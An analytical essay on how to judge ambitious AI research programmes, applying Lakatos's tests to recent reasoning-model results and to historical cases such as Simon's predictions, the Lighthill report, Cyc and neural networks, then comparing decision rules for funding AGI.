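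The sceptics did worse. None of their forecasts above predicted that AI would prove such theorems in 2026, and those who thought that language models only recombine their training data had reason to think it close to impossible. Suppose that in 2024 a believer in the labs' methods would have given a 20% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and a firm sceptic 1%. Both would have bet against it, but the result still multiplies the odds in the believer's favour by 20. However, those two numbers are guesses made in hindsight, and few people on either side published their own, so both sides can now claim to have thought it more likely than they did.

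### The change of training methods

By the time these results came out, the labs had changed their methods. Until 2024 they relied mainly on pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, and made each network larger than the last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts each problem many times, a grader checks the answers, and the steps that led to right answers become more likely. The model also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, so users can get more accurate answers by using more computation. Two months later, press reports described disappointing gains from the largest pretraining runs. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a conference that pretraining in its current form would end.

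A critic could argue that the labs saved the scaling prediction by changing what "scaling" meant. The word had referred to larger networks and more text, and the labs applied it to something else when those began to bring smaller gains. This change of plan does support people who had said that pretraining alone would not reach AGI. However, the labs did not stop pretraining. As The Decoder notes, GPT-4o was the foundation for o1, o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-5.5 could be the foundation for a later generation.

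The revision passes Lakatos's test if it predicted something that rivals did not expect and the prediction came true. OpenAI launched o1 with graphs showing that its accuracy in competition mathematics rose steadily as it trained or reasoned for longer. If that trend continued, models would solve much harder mathematics. Within three months o3 solved most of the puzzles in the first version of ARC. Models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad the next summer and solved the open problems the year after. Le Verrier's hidden planet is a fair comparison, because the revision led people to look for something new and they found it. The timing also supports the labs, since o1 appeared before the reports of disappointing pretraining, though the labs may have known about the problem before it was reported.

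The revision was less accurate about speed, at least at first. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Progress was faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so its gains should be largest where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of that year, AIs would have 50% time horizons of years to decades on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's November update fits the general pattern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new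 AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The change of method was therefore a progressive revision for mathematics and programming. It is unproven as a route to AGI, which also requires that skill learned on checkable problems carry over to problems nobody can check. There are early signs that it does. Faisal reports that a year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and that it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". One model on one task is thin evidence, but METR can repeat the test. If the ratings stay at that level while models keep improving rapidly at mathematics, that will be evidence against the prediction that skill carries over.

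### What a proof leaves untested

A famous theorem is a very hard problem, but it is also an unusually convenient one. Somebody else has already stated it exactly, and a checker can recognise a correct proof. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt. If a lab runs 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A proof checker discards a model's thousands of failed attempts and keeps the valid proof. A manager who asks the same model which of two products to develop has no such checker, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless to them. A proof therefore shows what the best of many attempts can achieve, but most jobs depend on the typical attempt.

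Benchmarks have a milder form of the same limitation, because a program can only mark tasks with clear answers. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six leading models on work from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of capabilities, and someone who believes in general ability would have expected at least those two to pass.

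### How the choice of forecasts biases a scorecard

AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled 5 of 12, and only the prediction of an Olympiad medal had come true. This is weak evidence against the optimists, because one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The list also favours predictions that are likely to fail, because a forecast usually becomes famous by being extreme. It includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, while a careful estimate that a benchmark score would rise by ten points would attract no attention. Only one of the twelve, LeCun's, comes from a prominent sceptic.

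Deadlines add another bias. A prediction that AI will do something by 2030 can be proved right at any time before then, but can be proved wrong only when the deadline passes. A sceptic who predicts that it won't therefore has to wait until 2030 to be proved right, but can be proved wrong sooner. A scorecard taken before the deadline is unfair to both sides unless it also counts the predictions that are still open.

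A prediction's grade also depends on what the grader chooses to measure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it does not test his forecast, because it does not show whether the software read scans better than people did.

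A fairer scorecard would list every forecast from a defined group before the outcomes are known, then score the probabilities. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. McLau's 60% for 2025 receives a penalty of 0.36 because the event did not happen, while a 5% forecast would have received 0.0025. The list would include people like Cotra, whose forecasts few people outside the field see. The executives' best-known predictions for 2025 were too high, while Cotra's for 2026 was too low.

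## How earlier ambitious AI programmes were judged

Many forecasts from the past few years are still unresolved. Older AI programmes have had decades to succeed or fail, so their outcomes can show whether the tests of prediction and revision would have helped a funder make good decisions at the time.

### Simon's four predictions

For the first three decades of the field, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons with them. In a 1957 lecture, two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted four developments within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length.

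| Prediction | By 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | No | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Debatable, since Simon named no critics | A concert audience in 1997 took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
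| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No | Still no |

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958). He advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. The joke is a fair criticism of predictions without a date, but Simon and Newell had given one, so their predictions could be proved wrong. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they interpreted his letter as calling them incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge.

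Simon was less careful about the result. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of e-mails, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The message was private and included a joke at his own expense, and the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* says he acknowledged that his chess date was off by a factor of four. Still, if a ten-year prediction can take forty years to come true and count as highly successful, the deadline had no purpose.

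The late successes are also weak evidence for Simon's methods. Deep Blue relied on search, which was central to symbolic AI, but the theorems of 2026 came from neural networks, which symbolic researchers had long treated as a rival. A prediction can therefore come true without vindicating the research programme behind it, as would happen to today's labs if somebody built AGI by a method that none of them uses.

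People who cite this period as a warning often exaggerate it. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of the original forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This defends Simon only partly, because comparative advantage determines who does which job most cheaply, and he still said machines would be able to do every job.

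Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong. The last group was probably right, because few people would have said in 2022, 50 years after the survey, that any machine had the intelligence of an adult.

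In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his predicted date moved sixteen years later. Good published each revision, but a funder who looked only at his latest forecast would not have seen the change.

### The Lighthill report

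The Science Research Council, the British government's main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, for an independent opinion of the field's record. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

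Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising printed characters. Category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots that could see, handle blocks and solve simple problems. He found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B. Since B was supposed to hold the field together, he doubted that AI was a coherent subject.

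His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Chess is a convenient example. If a player has about 35 legal moves in each position, the number of sequences of n moves is

35ⁿ

In a game with about 35 possible moves at each turn, there are about 2.8 million billion possible sequences of ten moves, counting both players' moves. A program that checks every sequence needs a computer 35 times as fast to look one move further ahead. Programs that had done well in small artificial worlds therefore failed in larger ones, and faster machines helped little. Lighthill observed that the successful programs were those that people had given a great deal of detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, such as how to infer a chemical's structure from measurements.

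In 1972, some of Lighthill's correspondents told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He advised comparing past predictions with performance before believing such claims. This was good advice, and both dates passed without any such machine.

Lighthill's judgements about particular tasks lasted less well. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", and he thought the prospects for commercially valuable machine translation were poor. By the late 1990s, neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on a substantial share of American bank cheques, and enormous numbers of people now use free translation software. Lighthill set no dates, so these developments do not strictly refute him, but he had treated the limits of 1972 methods as a guide to what later methods could do.

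The report caused what its archivists call a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited none of their papers. Britain resumed large-scale funding after 1982, partly in response to a Japanese project. The reversal does not show the cut was a mistake, since the Japanese project fell short of its aims.

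Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Lighthill's report falsified AI as a whole, a much stronger claim than Lighthill made. The argument is confused, because Meyer also calls AI "meaningless metaphysics" in Popper's sense, and Popper held that no observation can falsify a metaphysical claim. Meyer does make one testable prediction, that the combinatorial explosion would catch up with chess programs and more and more of the best players would be able to beat them. Instead, the programs have drawn further ahead. If the failure of Simon's chess prediction counts against symbolic AI, this failure should count against Meyer's argument.

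### Dreyfus's charge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI before Lighthill did. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people do not think by working through explicit rules. A good chess player notices a promising area of the board without checking every move, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus compared early success in AI to climbing a tree and calling it progress towards the moon, because he expected programs without these abilities to do well on simple problems and then stall.

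Muehlhauser judges that this criticism was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also says that Dreyfus was careless with words, often calling something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with symbolic methods. The difference matters because today's neural networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus was wrong about several abilities if we read him literally, but his argument against symbolic methods has held up much better.

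In the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, Dreyfus used Lakatos's term and called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. By his account, it had begun with impressive results in limited areas, but researchers who tried to extend them repeatedly failed to capture important features of everyday understanding. The description fits the search for general intelligence, but it fits less well if we count expert systems, programs that apply specialists' written-down knowledge to a narrow task. Symbolic researchers had revised their methods and correctly expected narrow programs with a lot of knowledge to work. One of them configured orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

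Lakatos had a standard for judging such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains through his criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap set out to show how facts support scientific theories, but he worked through a series of smaller problems, each arising from the last, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted replacing the original problem with a new one if the new one was at least as interesting, and called the change degenerating if it was less so. By that standard, expert systems were a degenerating change for anyone who wanted general intelligence, although they were a success for the software industry. An AGI lab could make the same kind of change today and earn a great deal of money from it.

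Dreyfus's 1992 charge was also easier to make than his 1965 criticism, because much more evidence about AI's progress was available by then. Muehlhauser admits he cannot know whether the 1965 report would have convinced him at the time, when the experts were dismissing it.

### A project with an end and a project without one

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Early plans also included conversation in ordinary language and automatic translation. The project's institute opened in 1982, and the government spent about 54 billion yen, a little over $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. The engineers chose to base everything on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions. They also chose to use many processors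 at once, aiming for 100 million to a billion logical steps per second.

The project produced working machines with hundreds of processors, which reached the lower end of that range. It did not produce computers that conversed or understood. Meanwhile, cheap general-purpose machines had become so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Apart from a small follow-up, the project ended on schedule. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that outsiders had exaggerated its goals.

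Supporters could have argued for a second decade, since the hardware worked and the applications needed more time. Because the project had a fixed term, they had to win that argument to get more money, whereas critics of an open-ended project have to win an argument to stop it. However, the fixed term limited only the cost. It would have ended the project on the same date even if the work had been promising, and it did not stop the planners from choosing one technical approach at the start and keeping to it while the computer industry moved to others.

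American companies responded to the Japanese plan by forming a research consortium in Texas, where Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. Cyc was an attempt to write down common sense in statements such as "nobody can be in two places at once." Lenat thought AI programs broke down so easily because they lacked this background. Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of it.

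Lenat first expected Cyc to take about ten years. In 1986 he estimated that it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules, almost a hundred times his estimate, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, about three times his estimate. In 2016 Lenat had said that the general part was largely done and that most of the remaining work was in specialist areas. He died in 2023, and his company still exists.

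Cyc had customers, including a large American hospital, so it had some value. But the original plan let its supporters explain every failure by saying that the system did not yet have enough knowledge. They could have made that explanation testable by stating how many rules Cyc would need before it began to learn from ordinary text, and which test would show that it had. The company published few results on public benchmarks, which made it hard for outsiders to judge its progress. Large language models eventually learned a great deal by reading, without Lenat's rules. He could still point to their unreliability, and in his last paper, written with Gary Marcus, he proposed combining the two approaches.

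### The programme that recovered

Neural networks had a worse record than symbolic AI for much of this time. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, attracted excited press coverage in 1958. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what such networks could do, and the proof of the simplest case takes only a few lines.

A one-layer network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it should answer "yes" only when exactly one input is 1.

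1. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
2. With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t ≥ 0.
3. Adding the inequalities in the first step gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t ≥ t.
4. The network therefore also answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

Funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing, according to the history that Muehlhauser quotes. A supporter in the 1970s could have replied that the proof covered only one layer. A network with a second layer can solve the problem by checking that at least one input is 1, but not both. However, there was not yet a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert had considered this reply and judged that extending the method to more layers would be "sterile", but they rightly called this an intuition and invited others to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart,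 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Networks with several layers then learned things that single-layer networks could not.

Supporters could also have cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1963 he wrote that simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, compared with about ten billion in the brain (the modern estimate is 86 billion). He expected no spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of nerve cells, but thought the work had "a long-range future". He was more optimistic about symbolic methods in the near term. A funder who followed Shannon would have put most of the money into symbolic AI and kept a little for networks, and in hindsight that split looks wise.

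A second bad period for neural networks began in the mid-1990s, when other learning methods did as well or better on the small datasets then available and were easier to analyse mathematically. Supporters had more to show this time, since networks were reading cheques and one had learned by 1992 to play backgammon close to the level of the best players. They could also have set themselves apart from their rivals by predicting that networks would gain more than other methods from extra data and faster computers. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network in the annual ImageNet contest for recognising photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

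During the bad years, however, both groups blamed a shortage. Neural-network researchers said they needed more data and faster computers, and Cyc's supporters said they needed more rules. Each group had some narrow successes. Only when the shortages ended did it become clear that the two programmes differed. Networks improved dramatically, while Cyc grew to many times the number of rules originally estimated and still did not learn by itself.

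Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, suggests a third verdict, "stagnant", for programmes that cannot make progress for reasons outside their control. Nobody can yet test the theories of such a programme, as in parts of fundamental physics, and Branahl argues that it deserves patience rather than condemnation. The category is useful but fits neural networks poorly, because researchers could test them on small problems throughout and often got mediocre results. It would fit an AGI programme even less well, since labs test new models all the time.

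### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

The resemblance between Cyc and neural networks illustrates the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos. Lakatos says that a degenerating programme may recover, so nobody should judge it too soon. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend points out that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. Adding a limit does not help, since the same argument for patience applies when the limit expires: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concludes that Lakatos's standards are either empty or open to Lakatos's own criticism of Popper.

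In 1974, for example, Lakatos's associate Peter Urbach, working with his encouragement, judged that the programme that explained group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly within the same populations from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, this put the environmental programme ahead.

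Lakatos answered the objection in a note to one of his papers. He thought his critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he says that one may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", but must not "deny its poor public record". Playing a risky game can be perfectly rational, he wrote, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He also says in the paper that the scores of rival programmes must always be on public display.

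He nevertheless advised journals to refuse papers that merely restate a degenerating programme's position or explain away the evidence against it, and said that research foundations "should refuse money". He said people who believed in such a programme could carry on, but mostly in private. He conceded that these decisions would be controversial and require common sense.

This addition reopens the problem, because a foundation has to decide in a particular year. If every foundation had followed the advice around 2004, research on neural networks might have ended. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a small group under Hinton, which included several of the people who later made the method succeed. Feyerabend would say that the foundations had no way of knowing when to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos never published a full answer and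 the question is still open.

A funder who can choose how much to give, rather than all or nothing, avoids part of the difficulty. Neural networks and symbolic AI would have scored similarly on the tests in 1973, since optimists in both camps had promised too much. Only neural networks later led to broadly capable machines, so a funder could not have used the scores to decide which programme to abandon, or when. But the scores could have given the funder reason to distrust the optimists' dates, ask for a public record of failed predictions, and avoid staking a large sum on either programme. Neural networks survived on small grants, and the very large spending came after 2012, once they had publicly outperformed their rivals. The Fifth Generation's planners committed to one approach before it had shown comparable results.

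Outsiders can also check whether a programme meets Lakatos's demand for honesty before its outcome is known. Good met this demand because he published his new dates, while Simon met it only in part. Cyc did poorly, whatever its technical merits, because few people outside the company could tell how well it worked.

### Why these cases are not a base rate

Defenders of the labs often cite neural networks, and critics often cite Cyc. Both examples are famous because of how they turned out, so neither shows how often a struggling programme recovers. Suppose 100 programmes struggle and two recover. Historians write about both recoveries and the two most expensive failures, and forget the other 96. A reader of the histories would conclude that half of all struggling programmes recover, when the true share is 2%. Histories can also understate the chance of recovery, since some of the forgotten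 programmes might have recovered with continued funding.

Collections of old forecasts have a similar flaw. Muehlhauser examined 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts outside AI were often too vague to score, so they offer little help.

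To estimate a real base rate, someone would have to list every programme a large funder supported in a given year, such as 1970, record how each looked at the time, and follow them all for several decades, including the forgotten ones.

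## Whether to pursue a goal whose odds are unknown

Nobody has compiled the list of programmes needed to calculate a base rate for AGI, so a lab's backers have to decide without one. They cannot just wait for a better estimate of the odds, because much of the evidence about whether AGI is reachable comes from trying to build it. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, and these are easiest to compare by applying them to the same invented numbers.

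### Expected value

Suppose that an AGI programme costs 1, and that it pays 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the probability of success, its expected value is

50p − 1

The programme breaks even at p = 2%. At 10% it is worth 4, and at 1% it loses 0.5.

Two per cent is a low threshold, and many sceptics would probably put the odds higher. Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that current approaches would produce AGI, but most people who call an event unlikely would still give it more than a two per cent chance.

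However, the lab needs more than AGI being reachable. Say it has a 30% chance that present methods lead to AGI, then a 30% chance of being among the first to get there, then a 20% chance of keeping enough of the profit to earn 50. The probability of success is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8%

which is just below break-even. Someone twice as hopeful about each step gets 14.4%, and someone half as hopeful gets about 0.2%. The programme is worth 6.2 to the optimist and −0.9 to the pessimist. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and under deep uncertainty there is no record of past cases that would show which of them is right. The payoff is just as open. If competition cut it from 50 to 10, the break-even probability would rise to 10%.

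A defender can reply that being unsure of p is no reason to abstain, because expected value depends only on the weighted average of the probabilities one takes seriously. Weighted equally, the three estimates average about 5.5%, well above the bar. The average falls to about 1% if the pessimist's figure gets 90% of the weight and the other two split the rest, and nothing in the evidence determines which weights to use.

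### Minimax regret

In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a decision rule that needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. Someone who follows the rule finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest.

| Option | If AGI is reachable | If it is not | Largest regret |
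|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Yields 49, regret 0 | Yields −1, regret 1 | 1 |
| Abstain | Yields 0, regret 49 | Yields 0, regret 0 | 49 |

Pursuing in vain loses 1 and wrongly abstaining forgoes 49, so the rule favours pursuit. It would do so even if the chance of success were one in a million, because the table doesn't include p. Other rules that don't use probabilities give a different answer. Abraham Wald's rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means abstaining, because its worst outcome is 0 and that of pursuit is −1. But the same reasoning would rule out opening any shop that might lose money.

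Minimax regret also depends heavily on which circumstances are listed. Suppose we add a third, in which the programme succeeds and the result is a loss of 100, cost included, whoever bears it. A lab that pursued would then have a regret of 100, and a lab that abstained would have none. The largest regret is now 100 for pursuing and 49 for abstaining, so the advice reverses. Any loss above 49 would reverse it, however improbable. Optimists and pessimists can therefore get opposite answers by omitting or including disaster, and the rule provides no way to settle which list is right.

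A lab can answer that its abstaining would not prevent the disaster because a rival would build the same system. Anthropic's "calculated bet" depends on this premise. If it is true, both options end in the same loss, pursuing brings little or no extra regret, and the rule favours pursuit again. On these numbers, the rule recommends abstaining only if doing so averts more than 49 of the 100. The argument then depends on how much one lab's restraint would change, which is partly an empirical question about its rivals.

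### Under-investing as the greater risk

The heads of two of the largest companies in the field have defended their spending by comparing how much they would regret investing too much or too little. On a call with investors in July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's transcript, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said that if Google did overinvest, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it elsewhere. In the table's terms, his argument was that the loss from pursuing in vain would be well below 1.

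Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same on the Access podcast in September 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk was "higher on the other side", where a company plans for superintelligence in five years, it proves possible in three, and the company is out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Another Fortune (2025) article, from a few days earlier, says Meta has committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to American data centres and infrastructure, including new hires.

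Both men compared the size of two mistakes without saying how likely either was, and Zuckerberg put a figure on only one. If overbuilding would cost Meta $200 billion and being late would cost it $1 trillion, building fast is the better bet when the chance that speed matters is above one in six. If being late would cost $10 trillion, the chance only needs to be above about 2%. Zuckerberg may well be right, but nobody can check his conclusion without a figure for the other mistake and the probability that speed matters.

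Much of what they fear losing is their position relative to competitors. Pichai said that the risk was greater "for us". If Google and Meta each invest for fear of the other, their combined spending can be enormous even if neither thinks AGI is likely, so the spending is poor evidence of what they believe about the odds. Both remarks also leave out the possibility that success would itself be a loss.

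### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Critics often say that this reasoning is Pascal's wager over again. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that we should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable, because belief costs something finite and the possible reward is infinite. For any probability p above zero and any finite cost c,

p × ∞ − c = ∞

Some supporters of the AGI race accept the comparison. *Infinity Missions*, an essay in the technology and business newsletter Not Boring, describes the upside of investing in AGI and the downside of abstaining as practically infinite, and the cost as finite if AGI turns out to be impossible. It quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who says that the people in control of the big technology companies believe they are racing to create a "Digital God" and are not even thinking about return on investment. Baker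 is probably exaggerating, since Pichai, one of the people he names, told investors in July 2024 that Google obsesses over every dollar it puts in.

The obvious objection is that the argument would justify any goal with a large enough prize, even a finite one. A project that costs 1 and pays N breaks even at a probability of 1/N, so its promoters can always lower the probability they need by promising a larger payoff. A company selling shares in an elixir of eternal life could promise a trillion times the investment, and investors would only have to accept that its chance of success was better than one in a trillion.

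Philosophers have other objections to the wager. Pascal's God need not be the only source of infinite reward, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. The counterpart for AGI is a system that ruins the people who build it. If infinite gains and infinite losses are both possible, the expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. An infinite prize also doesn't determine how much to spend, because spending one dollar has the same infinite expected value as spending a trillion if it leaves some chance of success. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* reports that mainstream philosophy has largely disregarded the wager because of objections like these.

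Defenders of the labs can fairly reply that the prize is finite and the probability is not minute. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this point about the dangers of AI, but it applies to the benefits too. People who have learned to think with numbers can reason tolerably well about a chance of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but get confused at 1 in a billion. Even very small chances can be worth acting on. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* gives the example of pilots, who practise for emergencies they are unlikely ever to meet. Building failures are also extremely rare, perhaps one for every million years that a structure stands, yet nobody thinks careful building inspection is a Pascal's wager.

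The comparison with aviation only partly supports the labs' case. Engineers know those small probabilities from long records of accidents and a good understanding of why things break, and nobody has a comparable record for AGI. The labs have indirect evidence, such as scaling laws that held over a large range and models that keep finishing longer tasks. This evidence is much better than anything the seller of the elixir could offer. These trends could also have failed to appear, and a backer who relies on them should become less willing to invest if they stop. One way to tell whether a backer is making Pascal's wager is to ask at what probability they would stop investing. Someone who names a figure such as 2% is not making it, because the wager requires investing at any probability above zero.

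### What useful products add

The other reply to the comparison with Pascal is that an AGI programme pays something even if it never produces AGI. Let b be the value of the useful products that a programme yields along the way. Its expected value becomes

50p + b − 1

and it breaks even at p = (1 − b)/50. If the products recover half the cost, the required probability falls from 2% to 1%. If they recover all of it, the programme breaks even with no chance of AGI at all, and the resemblance to Pascal disappears.

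The value of b is already substantial for some companies. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, says that Google's cloud revenue grew by 82% in a year because of strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Revenue can grow without covering the cost of the data centres, though, and some customers for AI infrastructure are AI developers themselves. If their bets failed, Google would lose part of its by-product just when it was supposed to reduce the loss.

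The calculation also counts revenue from products that a company might have made without pursuing AGI. A second company that aims only at useful software might spend 0.6 and earn 1.0, a gain of 0.4. An AGI lab spends 1.0 and earns the same 1.0 from the same products, plus a chance at the prize, so its expected gain is 50p. The lab does better only if p is above 0.8%. That is still a low bar, but since both companies earn the same from products, the comparison now depends on whether the chance of AGI is worth the extra 0.4 in spending.

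Not Boring credits the space race with a long list of technologies, from weather forecasting to cordless tools, and expects the AGI race to produce similar spin-offs. Some of the credit is deserved, since NASA bought solar cells when they were too expensive for almost anyone else. But the list, like many arguments from spin-offs, doesn't show what the same engineers would have produced if somebody had paid them to work on those technologies directly.

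Useful products make the bet safer without showing that AGI is reachable. In the early eighteenth century, Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, held the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger in custody to make him produce gold. Böttger never made any, but he helped to discover how to make hard porcelain, which Europeans had been importing from China at great expense. The factory founded at Meissen in 1710 is still in business. The investment turned out rather well for Augustus, although the porcelain was no evidence that anyone could turn lead into gold.

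A lab's accounts are a bad guide to how close it is to AGI. If someone would expect profitable coding assistants with a probability of 0.9 if present methods lead to AGI, and 0.8 if they do not, then by Bayes' rule the arrival of such assistants multiplies the odds that present methods lead to AGI by only 1.125. The theorems of 2026 are much stronger evidence, but they have brought in very little money so far.

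### Promise and the economy of research

An investor in a lab that does not yet make money needs some other sign of promise. Philosophers of science have worked on the same problem, because new theories are nearly always less well tested than the ones they would replace. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they would always pass over theories that were not yet fully developed.

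The economic approach comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He observed that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes time, energy and money. So scientists should consider how much knowledge they would gain for the cost of testing a hypothesis, as well as how likely it is to be true. An improbable hypothesis can be worth testing first if the test is cheap. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, expresses this trade-off as expected gain in knowledge minus cost. Knowledge and dollars have no common unit, but the formula can still rank two projects when they cost the same or have the same expected gain.

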